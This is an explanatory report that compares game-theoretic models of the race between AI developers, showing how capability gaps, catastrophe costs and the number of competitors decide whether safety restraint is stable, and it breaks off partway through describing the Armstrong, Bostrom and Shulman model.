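# How Differences Between AI Developers Change the Prospects for Cooperation on Safety

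## The standard model: a safety race between identical developers

In an AI race, several developers compete to be the first to build a more powerful AI system, and each can go faster by taking less care over safety. A developer is any actor that builds frontier AI and chooses how much safety to trade for speed. Most are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but in some models the developers are states, usually the United States and China. The winner expects to keep much of the gain from being first, whereas a serious accident could harm every developer and the public. Each developer may therefore go faster than it would if it could count on the others to slow down.

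In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). The obstacle, they write, is that a firm may expect its competitors to keep going at full speed while it holds back.

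Researchers usually analyse this obstacle with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Most of their models assume identical developers, with the same abilities, payoffs, beliefs and options. Real developers differ in all of these, and the differences can help or hinder cooperation. The identical case is the baseline for seeing what each difference changes.

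### The RAND model

A game consists of players, the options open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number measuring how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything that player cares about. Where chance plays a part, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Every player can still be worse off in an equilibrium than under some other set of choices.

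Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, apply these ideas to a race between two countries. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Exactly one country will build it. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The baseline pace is restraint and the accelerated pace is racing. Four quantities complete the model:

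- A is the payoff to the country that builds AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later. The difference A − B is the first-mover advantage.
- x is the probability that a restrained country comes first against a racing one. It lies between 0 and 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each comes first with probability 0.5.
- c is a cost that both countries bear if at least one of them races, even if the careful one happens to win. It stands for misuse, loss of control over the system, or conflict between great powers.

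These assumptions give the following expected payoffs.

| | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 restrains | Each: 0.5A + 0.5B | Country 1: xA + (1 − x)B − c<br>Country 2: (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| Country 1 races | Country 1: (1 − x)A + xB − c<br>Country 2: xA + (1 − x)B − c | Each: 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose first that Country 2 restrains. Country 1 gets 0.5A + 0.5B if it restrains too, and (1 − x)A + xB − c if it races. Racing therefore changes its payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The term (0.5 − x)(A − B), or D, is the increase in Country 1's chance of coming first multiplied by the gain from coming first rather than second. Country 1 does better by racing against a restrained rival when D is greater than c.

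Now suppose that Country 2 races. Country 1 bears the cost c whatever it does, so c doesn't affect the comparison, and racing is better by D. Since x is below 0.5 and A is above B, D is always positive, so Country 1's best reply is to race too, however large the catastrophe.

The game the countries are playing therefore depends on whether D is larger or smaller than c. If D is larger, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is the mutual race. If D is smaller, each country does best by matching what the other does, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both equilibria. The outcome then depends on what each country expects of the other. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

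To illustrate the switch, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. Then D = 0.25 × 8 = 2.

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races, the other restrains | 7 to the racer, 3 to the other | 3 to the racer, −1 to the other |
| Both race | 5 each | 1 each |

With c = 1, racing raises a country's payoff from 6 to 7 if its rival is restrained and from 3 to 5 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 5 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 6. With c = 5, racing against a restrained rival lowers a country's payoff from 6 to 3, so neither country wants to break an existing mutual restraint. But a country that expects its rival to race still prefers to race, because racing gives it 1 and restraint gives it −1.

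In the second case, whether a country does better to restrain depends on q, the probability that its rival restrains. Compared with racing, restraint gains c − D if the rival restrains and loses D if it does not, so restraint is the better choice when q is greater than D/c, which is 0.4 in the example. If c were only 2.5, the game would still be a coordination game, but each country would need to be at least 80 per cent sure that the other would restrain. A coordination game close to the dividing line may be almost as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma.

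Policy can move the line from either side. Raising B, for instance by guaranteeing that the country in second place shares in the benefits, lowers D. At c = 1, raising B from 2 to 7 reduces D to 0.75 and turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Better evidence of danger works through c, because the countries act on the cost that they perceive. Abraham and colleagues add that recognising the danger is not enough, since a country that believes its rival will race wants to race too. Each needs a way to verify what the other is doing. (They also study a version with repeated choices, where interim profits and the threat of retaliation come in.)

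The permanent pull towards a mutual race depends on the assumption that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong. Suppose that in the example the cost is 5 with one racer and 8 with two. If its rival races, a country then gets −2 by racing and −1 by showing restraint. Restraint becomes the better choice whether or not the rival races.

### The evolutionary model

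Countries in the RAND model calculate their best reply. In an evolutionary model, players instead copy strategies that have worked well for others, so successful strategies spread through the population. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents the version that many later studies of AI races extend.

In the standard model, teams compete in pairs to complete a fixed number of development steps. A safe team pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips the cost and moves at a higher speed, s. At s = 1.5, a race of 100 steps takes a safe team 100 rounds and an unsafe team about 67. The teams divide a modest market revenue in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they share if they finish together. Unsafe teams face two risks. A team that always plays unsafe has probability p_r of suffering a disaster and losing everything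 it has won. This probability falls in proportion if the team is unsafe only part of the time. Others may also detect unsafe conduct in any round, in which case the team loses its revenue for that round.

Han and colleagues allow three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe. A conditionally safe team begins safely and then copies its rival's previous move. It is a conditional cooperator, meaning a player that shows restraint as long as others do. The simulated population has 100 teams. From time to time, a team compares its payoff with another team's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to adopt the other team's strategy.

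The results depend on the length of the race. In a short race, the final prize is much larger than the revenue earned along the way, which simplifies the mathematics. Payoffs are averaged per round, so finishing early raises them, and they are scaled so that two safe teams get 1 each. A safe team loses to an unsafe one and gets roughly 0. The unsafe team wins the whole prize instead of half of it, and sooner, so it gets 2s(1 − p_r) on average. Two unsafe teams get s(1 − p_r) each.

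Two boundaries follow:

- All teams are better off if everyone is safe, compared with everyone being unsafe, when 1 is greater than s(1 − p_r). This holds when p_r is greater than 1 − 1/s.
- Safe play tends to spread when it earns more than unsafe play against a population that is half safe and half unsafe. The condition is that 1 + 0 exceeds 2s(1 − p_r) + s(1 − p_r), which holds when p_r is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

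At s = 1.5, the boundaries are at disaster probabilities of about 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, unsafe play spreads and gives the teams the higher average payoff. Above 0.78, safe play does both. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where the teams would do better if all were safe but imitation leads the population to unsafe play. They argue for regulating unsafe conduct in this zone and warn that the same rules could reduce welfare where the risk is low.

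That warning needs qualifying because the model measures welfare as the average payoff of the competing teams, which leaves out harm to the public. A team also can't lose more than its winnings in a disaster. A safe team that has already lost the prize therefore has almost nothing left to lose, which is why the boundaries of a short race don't move when Han and colleagues let a disaster strike the safe rival too. These payoffs can't represent a catastrophe that leaves everyone far worse off than an ordinary defeat, as a large c does in the RAND model.

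The dilemma zone contains both of the games described earlier, as the payoffs at s = 1.5 show. If p_r is 0.5, an unsafe team gets 1.5 against a safe one, more than the 1 it would get by being safe, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If p_r is 0.7, the unsafe team gets only 0.9, so safety is the best reply to safety. Unsafe play still spreads, because a team loses more by being the only safe one in a pair (it gets 0 instead of 0.45) than by being the only unsafe one (0.9 instead of 1). The game changes from one to the other at p_r = 1 − 1/(2s), which is about 0.67 when s = 1.5.

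Conditional cooperators do not make safety more likely in a short race. A conditionally safe team falls behind an unsafe rival in the first round, never catches up, and loses the prize, so both boundaries are the same with or without this strategy. The number of teams matters more. Increasing it from two to five per race leaves the lower boundary at 0.33 but raises the upper one to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

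In long races, where the prize is remote, revenue in each round matters more than speed, and the chance of detection is a large part of what restrains unsafe play. The opposite dilemma can then arise, in which safe play spreads even though the teams would earn more by taking risks.

The thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78 apply to the model and are not estimates for the actual industry. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, notes that regulators would need data on both the risk and the gain from taking it, which are usually missing early in development. The thresholds also change with the details of the game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs in which two safe players get 59 each and a safe player facing an unsafe one gets 5.4. Before accounting for the risk of disaster, an unsafe player gets up to 121.6 against a safe player and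 up to 68 against an unsafe one. Unsafe play is the only equilibrium below a disaster probability of 0.515, both safe and unsafe play are equilibria from 0.515 to 0.921, and only safe play is an equilibrium above 0.921. The order of these regions is similar to that in the earlier model, but the thresholds are different.

### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game?

Analysts disagree about which game the real race resembles, and the answer affects what an agreement would have to contain. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to cheat even when it is sure the other will comply, so an agreement needs penalties or a change in the payoffs. In a coordination game, each side wants to comply if it is confident enough that the other will, so the main task is to provide that confidence.

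*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives a plain version of the first view. If competitors hold back, a developer that accelerates may capture the entire market, and if they accelerate, a developer that holds back becomes obsolete, so it should accelerate either way. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) likewise begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the highest economic growth but the two sabotage each other in equilibrium. Such arguments hold only if a developer's own share of a disaster harms it less than the chance of a lead benefits it. In the RAND model, this condition is D > c.

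Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that advocates of racing often make, that artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. They conclude that a race would then raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the technology and of undermining liberal democracy, so states should prefer cooperation. They call this situation a trust dilemma. Others call it a stag hunt, after Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone, which an opinion article in Fortune (2026) applies to global competition in AI. Both terms describe a coordination game with two equilibria, in which mutual restraint is the better one.

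*Against racing to AGI* (2025) assigns each country a payoff of 5 if neither races. If only one races, that country gets 3 and the other gets 0. These figures illustrate the argument but do not prove it, because changing the 3 to a 6 would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be compared with victory. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay for a general audience, reduces this to one threshold. Suppose that nothing happens if both sides pause, and that a side which builds superintelligence alone either wins or causes a disaster k times as bad as victory is good. Building alone is worse than a mutual pause, and the race is a coordination game, when the probability of disaster is greater than 1/(1 + k). This threshold is 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as victory is good, 10 per cent if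 it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

The essay answers a common argument for racing, that a rival's victory would be intolerable. In its model, the payoff from losing does not affect the threshold. Fear of losing explains why a side races when it expects the other to race, but a side that expects the other to pause has no such loss to fear. In the RAND model, the payoff from coming second does matter, because countries that show restraint still develop AGI, only more carefully, and each has an even chance of coming second. In the essay's model, sides that show restraint do not build AGI. A complete and credible halt therefore removes the fear of losing, but a slower race does not, so an argument that is sound for one proposal may fail for the other.

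The game can also depend on which choice is being modeled. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks built from game-theoretic scenarios, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The same developers could face both at once, racing to train larger models while each would gladly adopt a common safety test if the others did. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions the premise that racing benefits developers. The fact that they are hurrying does not show that hurrying is good for them, even on selfish grounds.

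In some recent models, the size of the risk determines which game the developers play. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change their speed at any time, while safety advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow with the gap. If the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At an intermediate hazard, both racing and pacing (holding back so that safety can keep up) are equilibria. At a high hazard, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that pauses can rely on its rival's interest in avoiding disaster.

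Their formulas imply that, if the hazard above the safety threshold is constant, two equal firms at that threshold would both prefer joint pacing to a joint race when the hazard exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum speed of development, and α − β is the growth rate of profits when both firms race. If profits would grow by 20 per cent a year in a race and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the break-even hazard is roughly one chance in ten each year. Faster safety progress lowers this figure because the firms give up less growth by pacing.

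The table sets the equilibrium conditions of these models side by side. The figures for the short race follow from the simplified payoffs above.

| Model | Only racing is stable | Racing and restraint are both stable | Only restraint is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, one choice | c below D | c above D | Never |
| Han and colleagues, short race, s = 1.5 | p_r below 0.67 | p_r above 0.67 | Never, short of certain disaster |
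| *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* | p_r below 0.515 | p_r from 0.515 to 0.921 | p_r above 0.921 |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Low hazard | Intermediate hazard | High hazard |

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a similar conclusion for states considering a moratorium on superintelligence. Depending on how bad the states think losing control would be, the only stable outcome can be a race, the only stable outcome can be a pause, or the outcome can depend on whether they trust each other. The paper notes that the prisoner's dilemma is only part of the first case. No one has measured the quantities that would show which case the real race fits, so it should not be assumed to be either a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust. In these models, greater perceived danger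 favours restraint, and over a wide range of risk, each developer's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

### What identical developers have in common

These results depend on treating the players as copies of one another, though the models differ in which features they equalise. The assumption removes six kinds of difference:

- In capability, no developer starts with better technology. Two countries that choose the same pace in the RAND model have equal chances, and skipping safety gives every team in the evolutionary model the same speed s.
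- In appetite for risk, all developers weigh a possible disaster against a possible victory in the same way.
- In beliefs, they agree on how likely a disaster is and on how much racing would help.
- In honesty, no developer has a hidden character that the others must guess. Conditionally safe teams observe correctly what their rivals did in the previous round.
- In patience, a choice made only once leaves no room for differences. Where time does enter, as in the model of Fudenberg and Koh, both firms discount future profits at the same rate.
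- In influence, each team in the evolutionary population is as likely as any other to serve as an example, an assumption that versions with networks drop.

Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs and differing perceptions among the limitations of their model. One country might gain more than the other from arriving first, or might be better able to push the risks onto others, and two governments might draw different conclusions from the same information. Each country would then have its own D and c, and the two could be on opposite sides of the dividing line.

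## A gap in capability between leader and follower

Two equally capable developers gain equally from cutting corners. When one is ahead, it will probably win even at a careful pace, so racing adds little to its chances. The follower will probably lose at that pace, so it has more to gain from speed. A capability gap therefore tends to make the leader more cautious and the follower less so. Whether the gap makes the race safer depends on which effect is larger and on how much damage a reckless follower can do.

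### A one-shot model

The preprint by Roussel and colleagues on a moratorium on superintelligence includes such a gap. Two states choose once, at the same time, between pausing and racing. Their payoffs depend on four quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap, which combines computing power, research progress and economic size. It is 0 when the states are equal and has no upper limit.
- W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W.
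- C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, which both states bear. It is measured against a safe win, so C = 2.5 means that losing control is two and a half times as bad as a safe win is good.
- σ is technological uncertainty. When σ is small, even a slight lead almost guarantees victory. When it is large, luck matters more.

A state that pauses has a safety level, s, of 1. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. Only the winner can cause the catastrophe.

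If both states choose the same pace, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning (the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing) by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. A pausing state can still win, so a pause in this model is not a complete halt. If both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely.

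Each state has two thresholds for C. Let p be its own probability of winning when both choose the same pace.

- It answers a pause with a pause if C is at least W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − p)/(1 − s) − 1.
- It answers a race with a pause if C is at least sW(e^B − 1)(1 − p)/(1 − s) − 1.

Both thresholds contain 1 − p, the state's probability of losing at equal pace. A larger gap lowers this probability for the leader and raises it for the follower, so the leader's thresholds fall and the follower's rise.

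The thresholds divide the possible cases into four outcomes. In Safe Harmony, the only equilibrium is for both developers to pause. In Trust, the developers face a coordination game. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. In Preemption, both race.

Roussel and colleagues show these regions in charts, one of which uses W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the paper's formulas, using those values and s = 0.85. At a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states choose the same pace.

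| | Lowest C at which it answers a pause with a pause | Lowest C at which it answers a race with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, no gap | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Leader, gap of 0.2 | −0.38 (so always) | 1.35 |
| Follower, gap of 0.2 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

When C = 2.5 and there is no gap, the game is a coordination game because C lies between 1.59 and 8.86. With the same C and a gap of 0.2, the payoffs lead the leader to pause whatever the follower does, and the follower to race whatever the leader does.

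| Choices at C = 2.5 | No gap | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 each | Leader 0.88, follower 0.12 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | 0.39 to the racer, −0.12 to the other | Leader 0.48, follower 0.18 |
| Leader races, follower pauses | 0.39 to the racer, −0.12 to the other | Leader 0.46, follower −0.33 |
| Both race | 0.05 each | Leader 0.37, follower −0.27 |

If its rival pauses, the leader can raise its chance of winning from 88 to 97 per cent by racing. That gain of nine percentage points is not worth a 15 per cent risk of losing control. The follower can more than triple its chance, from 12 to 38 per cent, so it accepts the risk.

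### Small gaps and large gaps

The same gap can remove a good outcome or a bad one, depending on C. At C = 1.5, two equal states both race, but a gap of 0.2 makes the leader pause. At C = 4, equal states could both pause or both race, and a gap of 0.2 leaves mutual pausing as the only equilibrium. The leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too, although it would have raced against a racing leader. But at C = 2.5, the gap removes the mutual pause that equal states could have reached by trusting each other.

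Other gap sizes, worked out in the same way, show that the effect does not run in one direction.

| Gap | Leader's chance of winning at equal pace | C = 1.5 | C = 2.5 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Both race | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race |
| 0.1 | 73% | Both race | Both race | Both pause or both race |
| 0.2 | 88% | Leader pauses, follower races | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
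| 0.4 | 98% | Leader pauses, follower races | Leader pauses, follower races | Leader pauses, follower races |

At C = 2.5, a gap of 0.1 makes catastrophe more likely than either no gap or a gap of 0.2. The follower is far enough behind to reject a mutual pause, but the leader isn't far enough ahead to ignore a racing follower, so both race, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. At a gap of 0.2, only the follower races. It wins 38 per cent of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is about 6 per cent. At a gap of 0.4, the chance is about 1 per cent.

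At C = 2.5, a gap of 0.2 raises the risk from zero to 6 per cent if equal states would have trusted each other and paused, but lowers it from 15 to 6 per cent if they would both have raced. The gap therefore reduces the average risk if equal states would both have raced more than about 38 per cent of the time.

With these values, the follower's threshold for answering a pause with a pause never rises above about 4.18, so if C is higher than that, mutual pausing is an equilibrium at any gap. Reducing the winner's advantage lowers the threshold. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the follower's threshold at a gap of 0.2 drops from 3.56 to 2.19, and mutual pausing becomes the only equilibrium at C = 2.5. Greater uncertainty also lowers the threshold, because shortcuts improve a state's odds less when luck matters more. At σ = 0.2, the follower's threshold is 1.57.

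Two features of the formulas limit how well these numbers apply to a real race. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two states' probabilities of winning always add up to one, so one of them always builds it. The same quantity, 1 − s, also determines both how dangerous racing is and how much faster it makes development. The model therefore cannot represent a shortcut that is very dangerous but saves little time, or one that saves a lot of time at little risk.

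### When a follower cuts corners

In the last row of the table, a follower with almost no chance of winning still races. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, reaches a different result. In its model, a follower that is behind takes risks if it still has a reasonable chance of winning, but holds back if its technology is too weak.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, moving through three levels of knowledge at random intervals. In each period, each state can wait or deploy a version of the technology no more advanced than its own level. A version at a state's own level is more likely to cause a disaster than one a level below it. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is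 a disaster. The enmity between the states, e, lies between 0 and 1, so disaster is always worse than defeat.

Suppose that the leader is at level 2 and the follower at level 1, so only the leader can deploy a level 1 version with some understanding to spare. Suppose also that each attempt with a level 1 version has a 14 per cent chance of ending the race. For the leader, this consists of a 13 per cent chance of victory and a 1 per cent chance of disaster. For the follower, it consists of a 3 per cent chance of victory and an 11 per cent chance of disaster. (Stafford and colleagues use these two disaster risks; the rest of the example is an illustration.) Finally, suppose that the leader keeps deploying the level 1 version and that knowledge grows too slowly to matter.

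If the follower waits, the probability of disaster is about 7 per cent, and otherwise the leader wins. If the follower deploys too, the probability of disaster rises to 43 per cent, while the leader wins 46 per cent of the time and the follower 11 per cent. Deploying is still better for the follower if e is above about 0.77, mainly because it lowers the chance of defeat, though it makes disaster much more likely.

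If the follower reached level 2, it could deploy the same version as cautiously as the leader, and the risk would fall back to 7 per cent. A close race can therefore be safer than an uneven one. Stafford and colleagues prove, for a range of parameter values, that the gap is more dangerous than the tie when enmity multiplied by the performance of level 1 technology exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, the follower waits until it has caught up, and the tie is more dangerous. If that product is very low, both states wait for full mastery, and neither situation carries any risk. These results describe the equilibrium with the lowest risk, so real states could do worse where there are several equilibria.

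The two models disagree about a distant follower mainly because they assume different things about who can cause a disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner can, so a follower with a 2 per cent chance of winning can race at almost no risk to anyone, since its shortcuts matter only if it wins. In Stafford and colleagues' model, deploying an ineffective technology can still cause a disaster. As the technology becomes less effective, the follower's chance of winning falls but the danger remains, and eventually the gamble is no longer worthwhile.

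*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) sets out both possibilities in a model where developers spend money on safety and performance. In its main case, any developer may cause a disaster, so the probability of avoiding one is the product of the developers' individual probabilities. In the alternative, only the winner's safety counts. If a leader is 99 per cent safe, a follower is 80 per cent safe, and the leader wins nine times out of ten, the overall probability of safety is about 79 per cent in the first case and 97 per cent in the second. A large lead therefore protects against a careless follower only if the danger comes from the system that wins. If an experimental system can escape or enable an attack before anyone has won, the follower's carelessness matters however far behind it is.

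In Stafford and colleagues' model, safer technology does not always lower the overall risk of disaster. In one example, with e = 0.3 and the race starting from a gap, both states deploy at the limit of their knowledge if each attempt carries a disaster risk below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which the follower waits. Above 20 per cent, there is one in which the leader waits as well. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would then deploy. Reducing it further would lower the overall risk.

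Lower enmity never increases the risk in this model, so reducing it is a more dependable aim than changing the gap. Helping the follower catch up might make it more careful, and helping the leader pull away might make the follower give up, but Stafford and colleagues caution against basing either policy on their results. An outside power would need to know how desperate the follower is and how well its technology works, and a mistake about either could make the race more dangerous.

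### Effort in lopsided contests

Contest theory, the branch of economics that studies competition for a prize, gives a more hopeful prediction about gaps. In its standard model, the more unequal two contestants are, the less effort both make. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) describes the usual explanation, which is that the weaker contestant tries less hard because it sees little chance of winning, and the stronger one expects this and eases off too.

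A common version is the Tullock contest, in which a contestant's probability of winning is its share of total effort, weighted by ability. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a unit of effort costs 1. If the leader's effort is *a* times as effective as the follower's, each spends 100*a*/(1 + *a*)² in equilibrium. Two equal contestants spend 25 each. If the leader's effort is three times as effective, both spend about 19 and the leader wins 75 per cent of the time. At nine times as effective, both spend 9 and the leader wins 90 per cent of the time.

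The paper's own tournament data do not fully fit this pattern. One possible explanation in the paper is that stronger contestants misjudge how weaker ones will respond to a larger gap in ability.

The prediction can still hold when the contestants share a risk. Suppose each unit of effort by either contestant adds a small risk of disaster, with an average loss of h to each of them. Each then behaves as if a unit of effort cost 1 + h instead of 1, so both efforts fall in the same proportion and a larger gap still reduces them. This assumes that effort means speed, that speed is expensive, and that one developer's effort is as dangerous as the other's.

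An AI race may break all three conditions. Safety work also takes effort, so a discouraged follower might do less of it. Cutting corners can save money as well as time, so a developer may be able to race without spending more. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, racing has no downside except the danger, and widening the gap from 0 to 0.1 can rule out a mutual pause. A follower may also create more danger than the leader with the same effort, because it understands its technology less well. The result from contest theory is therefore a reason to expect less spending in a lopsided race, but it implies less risk only under further assumptions.

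*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how far weakening competition could reduce the risk of catastrophe. It separates two causes of racing: laboratories compete for the prize, and each ignores the part of the danger that falls on others. In the baseline calibration, the reported differences imply a catastrophe probability of 75 per cent when laboratories race and 6 per cent when they coordinate. Removing only the contest for the prize lowers the probability to 12 per cent, so by this measure the contest accounts for 91 per cent of the avoidable risk.

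The share of avoidable risk attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. If laboratories take the harm to others into account but still compete for the prize, the probability is 33 per cent. Ending the contest after that accounts for only 39 per cent of the avoidable risk. These figures come from a calibrated model and are not forecasts. They suggest that a lead large enough to end the contest could remove much of the pressure to race, even if the leader remained indifferent to harming others, while a lead that only discourages the follower would reduce that pressure less.

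### Resources and the number of developers

A developer's capability depends partly on its resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

Dividing the same total resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, because the firms shift spending from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. If there are few, extra resources can reduce the risk that AGI leads to catastrophe, since firms have room to spend more on safety. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources increase the risk.

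Firms expect to benefit from racing only below the same critical number. Above it, they race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. In her university's account (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. A firm's decision to keep racing is therefore poor evidence that it considers the race worthwhile.

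These findings concern the number of firms and the resources of each, not a gap in capability between them. Neither the paper's abstract nor the university's account gives a result for firms with unequal resources. A merger could reduce the number of competitors while leaving one firm far ahead, and the two changes might have opposite effects on risk. The finding that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms does not show that safety would improve if only the leader received them, or that a follower would spend them on safety.

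Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to slower and safer development, because its rivals respond by slowing down. In the example at C = 2.5 and a gap of 0.2, by contrast, the follower races whether or not the leader pauses. The results differ partly because a firm that divides a budget can respond by moving a little of it to safety, whereas a state in the example must either pause or race.

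### Finer choices, later moves and more players

Roussel and colleagues assume two players, one decision and two options, and they list all three as limitations. They defend including only two options by arguing that governments decide in broad terms. They also suggest that a third option, continuing development with more attention to safety, might be rational under some conditions.

The results change considerably if the formulas let states choose any level of safety, rather than only pausing or racing. With W = 1, a state facing a fully safe rival chooses full safety only if C is at least (1 − p)/σ − 1. At σ = 0.1, this threshold is 4 for equal states and about 7.8 for the follower at a gap of 0.2, compared with 1.59 and 3.56 when there are only two options. At C = 4, the follower therefore no longer joins the leader's pause. Its best choice is to accept about a 7 per cent risk of losing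 control if it wins, which almost doubles its chance of winning, from 12 to 21 per cent. The leader still prefers full safety. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 1.5 per cent, compared with zero when the follower must either pause or race. An agreement that rules out only the most reckless behaviour could therefore still leave the follower with a reason to take this smaller risk.

When developers can act again later, a follower that races now may still hold back once it catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the more capable firm, so a follower adds none until it reaches the leader. In their pacing equilibrium, the follower therefore races whenever it is behind, while the leader may slow down and let it catch up. If they meet close enough to the safety threshold, both then hold back.

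In one example, the leader starts exactly at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10. Safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. If the leader keeps pace with safety and the follower develops at full speed, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If both then keep pace with safety, development remains safe permanently from the moment the leader slows down. If the leader expects the race to resume after the follower catches up, slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing at once. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. When safety is far behind, the leader never slows down, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave both firms exposed to the danger in the meantime.

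*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, models a race in which stopping is final. A firm that keeps racing after its rival stops gains an advantage only until it learns that the rival has stopped, because it then has no reason to continue. If it learns quickly, the advantage is small and the firm has little temptation to hold out. A one-shot model leaves out this response, so it can overstate what a developer gains from racing while its rival is careful.

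Over a longer period, the size of the gap also affects whether the two sides can make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, examines a leader that shares technology with a follower in return for restraint. It concludes that if early advances bring little benefit, a follower that is far enough behind can be persuaded not to compete. If those benefits are larger and the stakes of finishing first are high, the follower must also be close enough for the leader to want a deal, so the two can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

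With more than two players, the number sharing the lead also matters. When Stafford and colleagues add a third state to their model, one leader and two followers is the safest arrangement if enmity or the performance of level 1 technology is fairly low. A three-way tie is safest if both are high. In between, two leaders and one follower can be safer than either. The gap between first and second place would not distinguish two leaders from a three-way tie, since it is zero in both cases. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to make a pause harder to sustain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that, in its calibrated cases, total risk rises with the number of laboratories even when the hazard from each stays the same.

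## What developers know about each other's capability

In most of the models so far, both sides know the size of the gap between them. Real developers often have to guess, because a company can use its best AI system internally before releasing it and a state can hide a whole programme. Publishing capabilities could calm a race if a distant follower learns that it has little chance of winning, but could make the race worse if two rivals learn that they are almost level.

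### A race between teams of random strength

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, compare these effects in a model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The race has four steps:

1. Each team receives a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ. All values are equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
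3. Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions have no effect on the risk.

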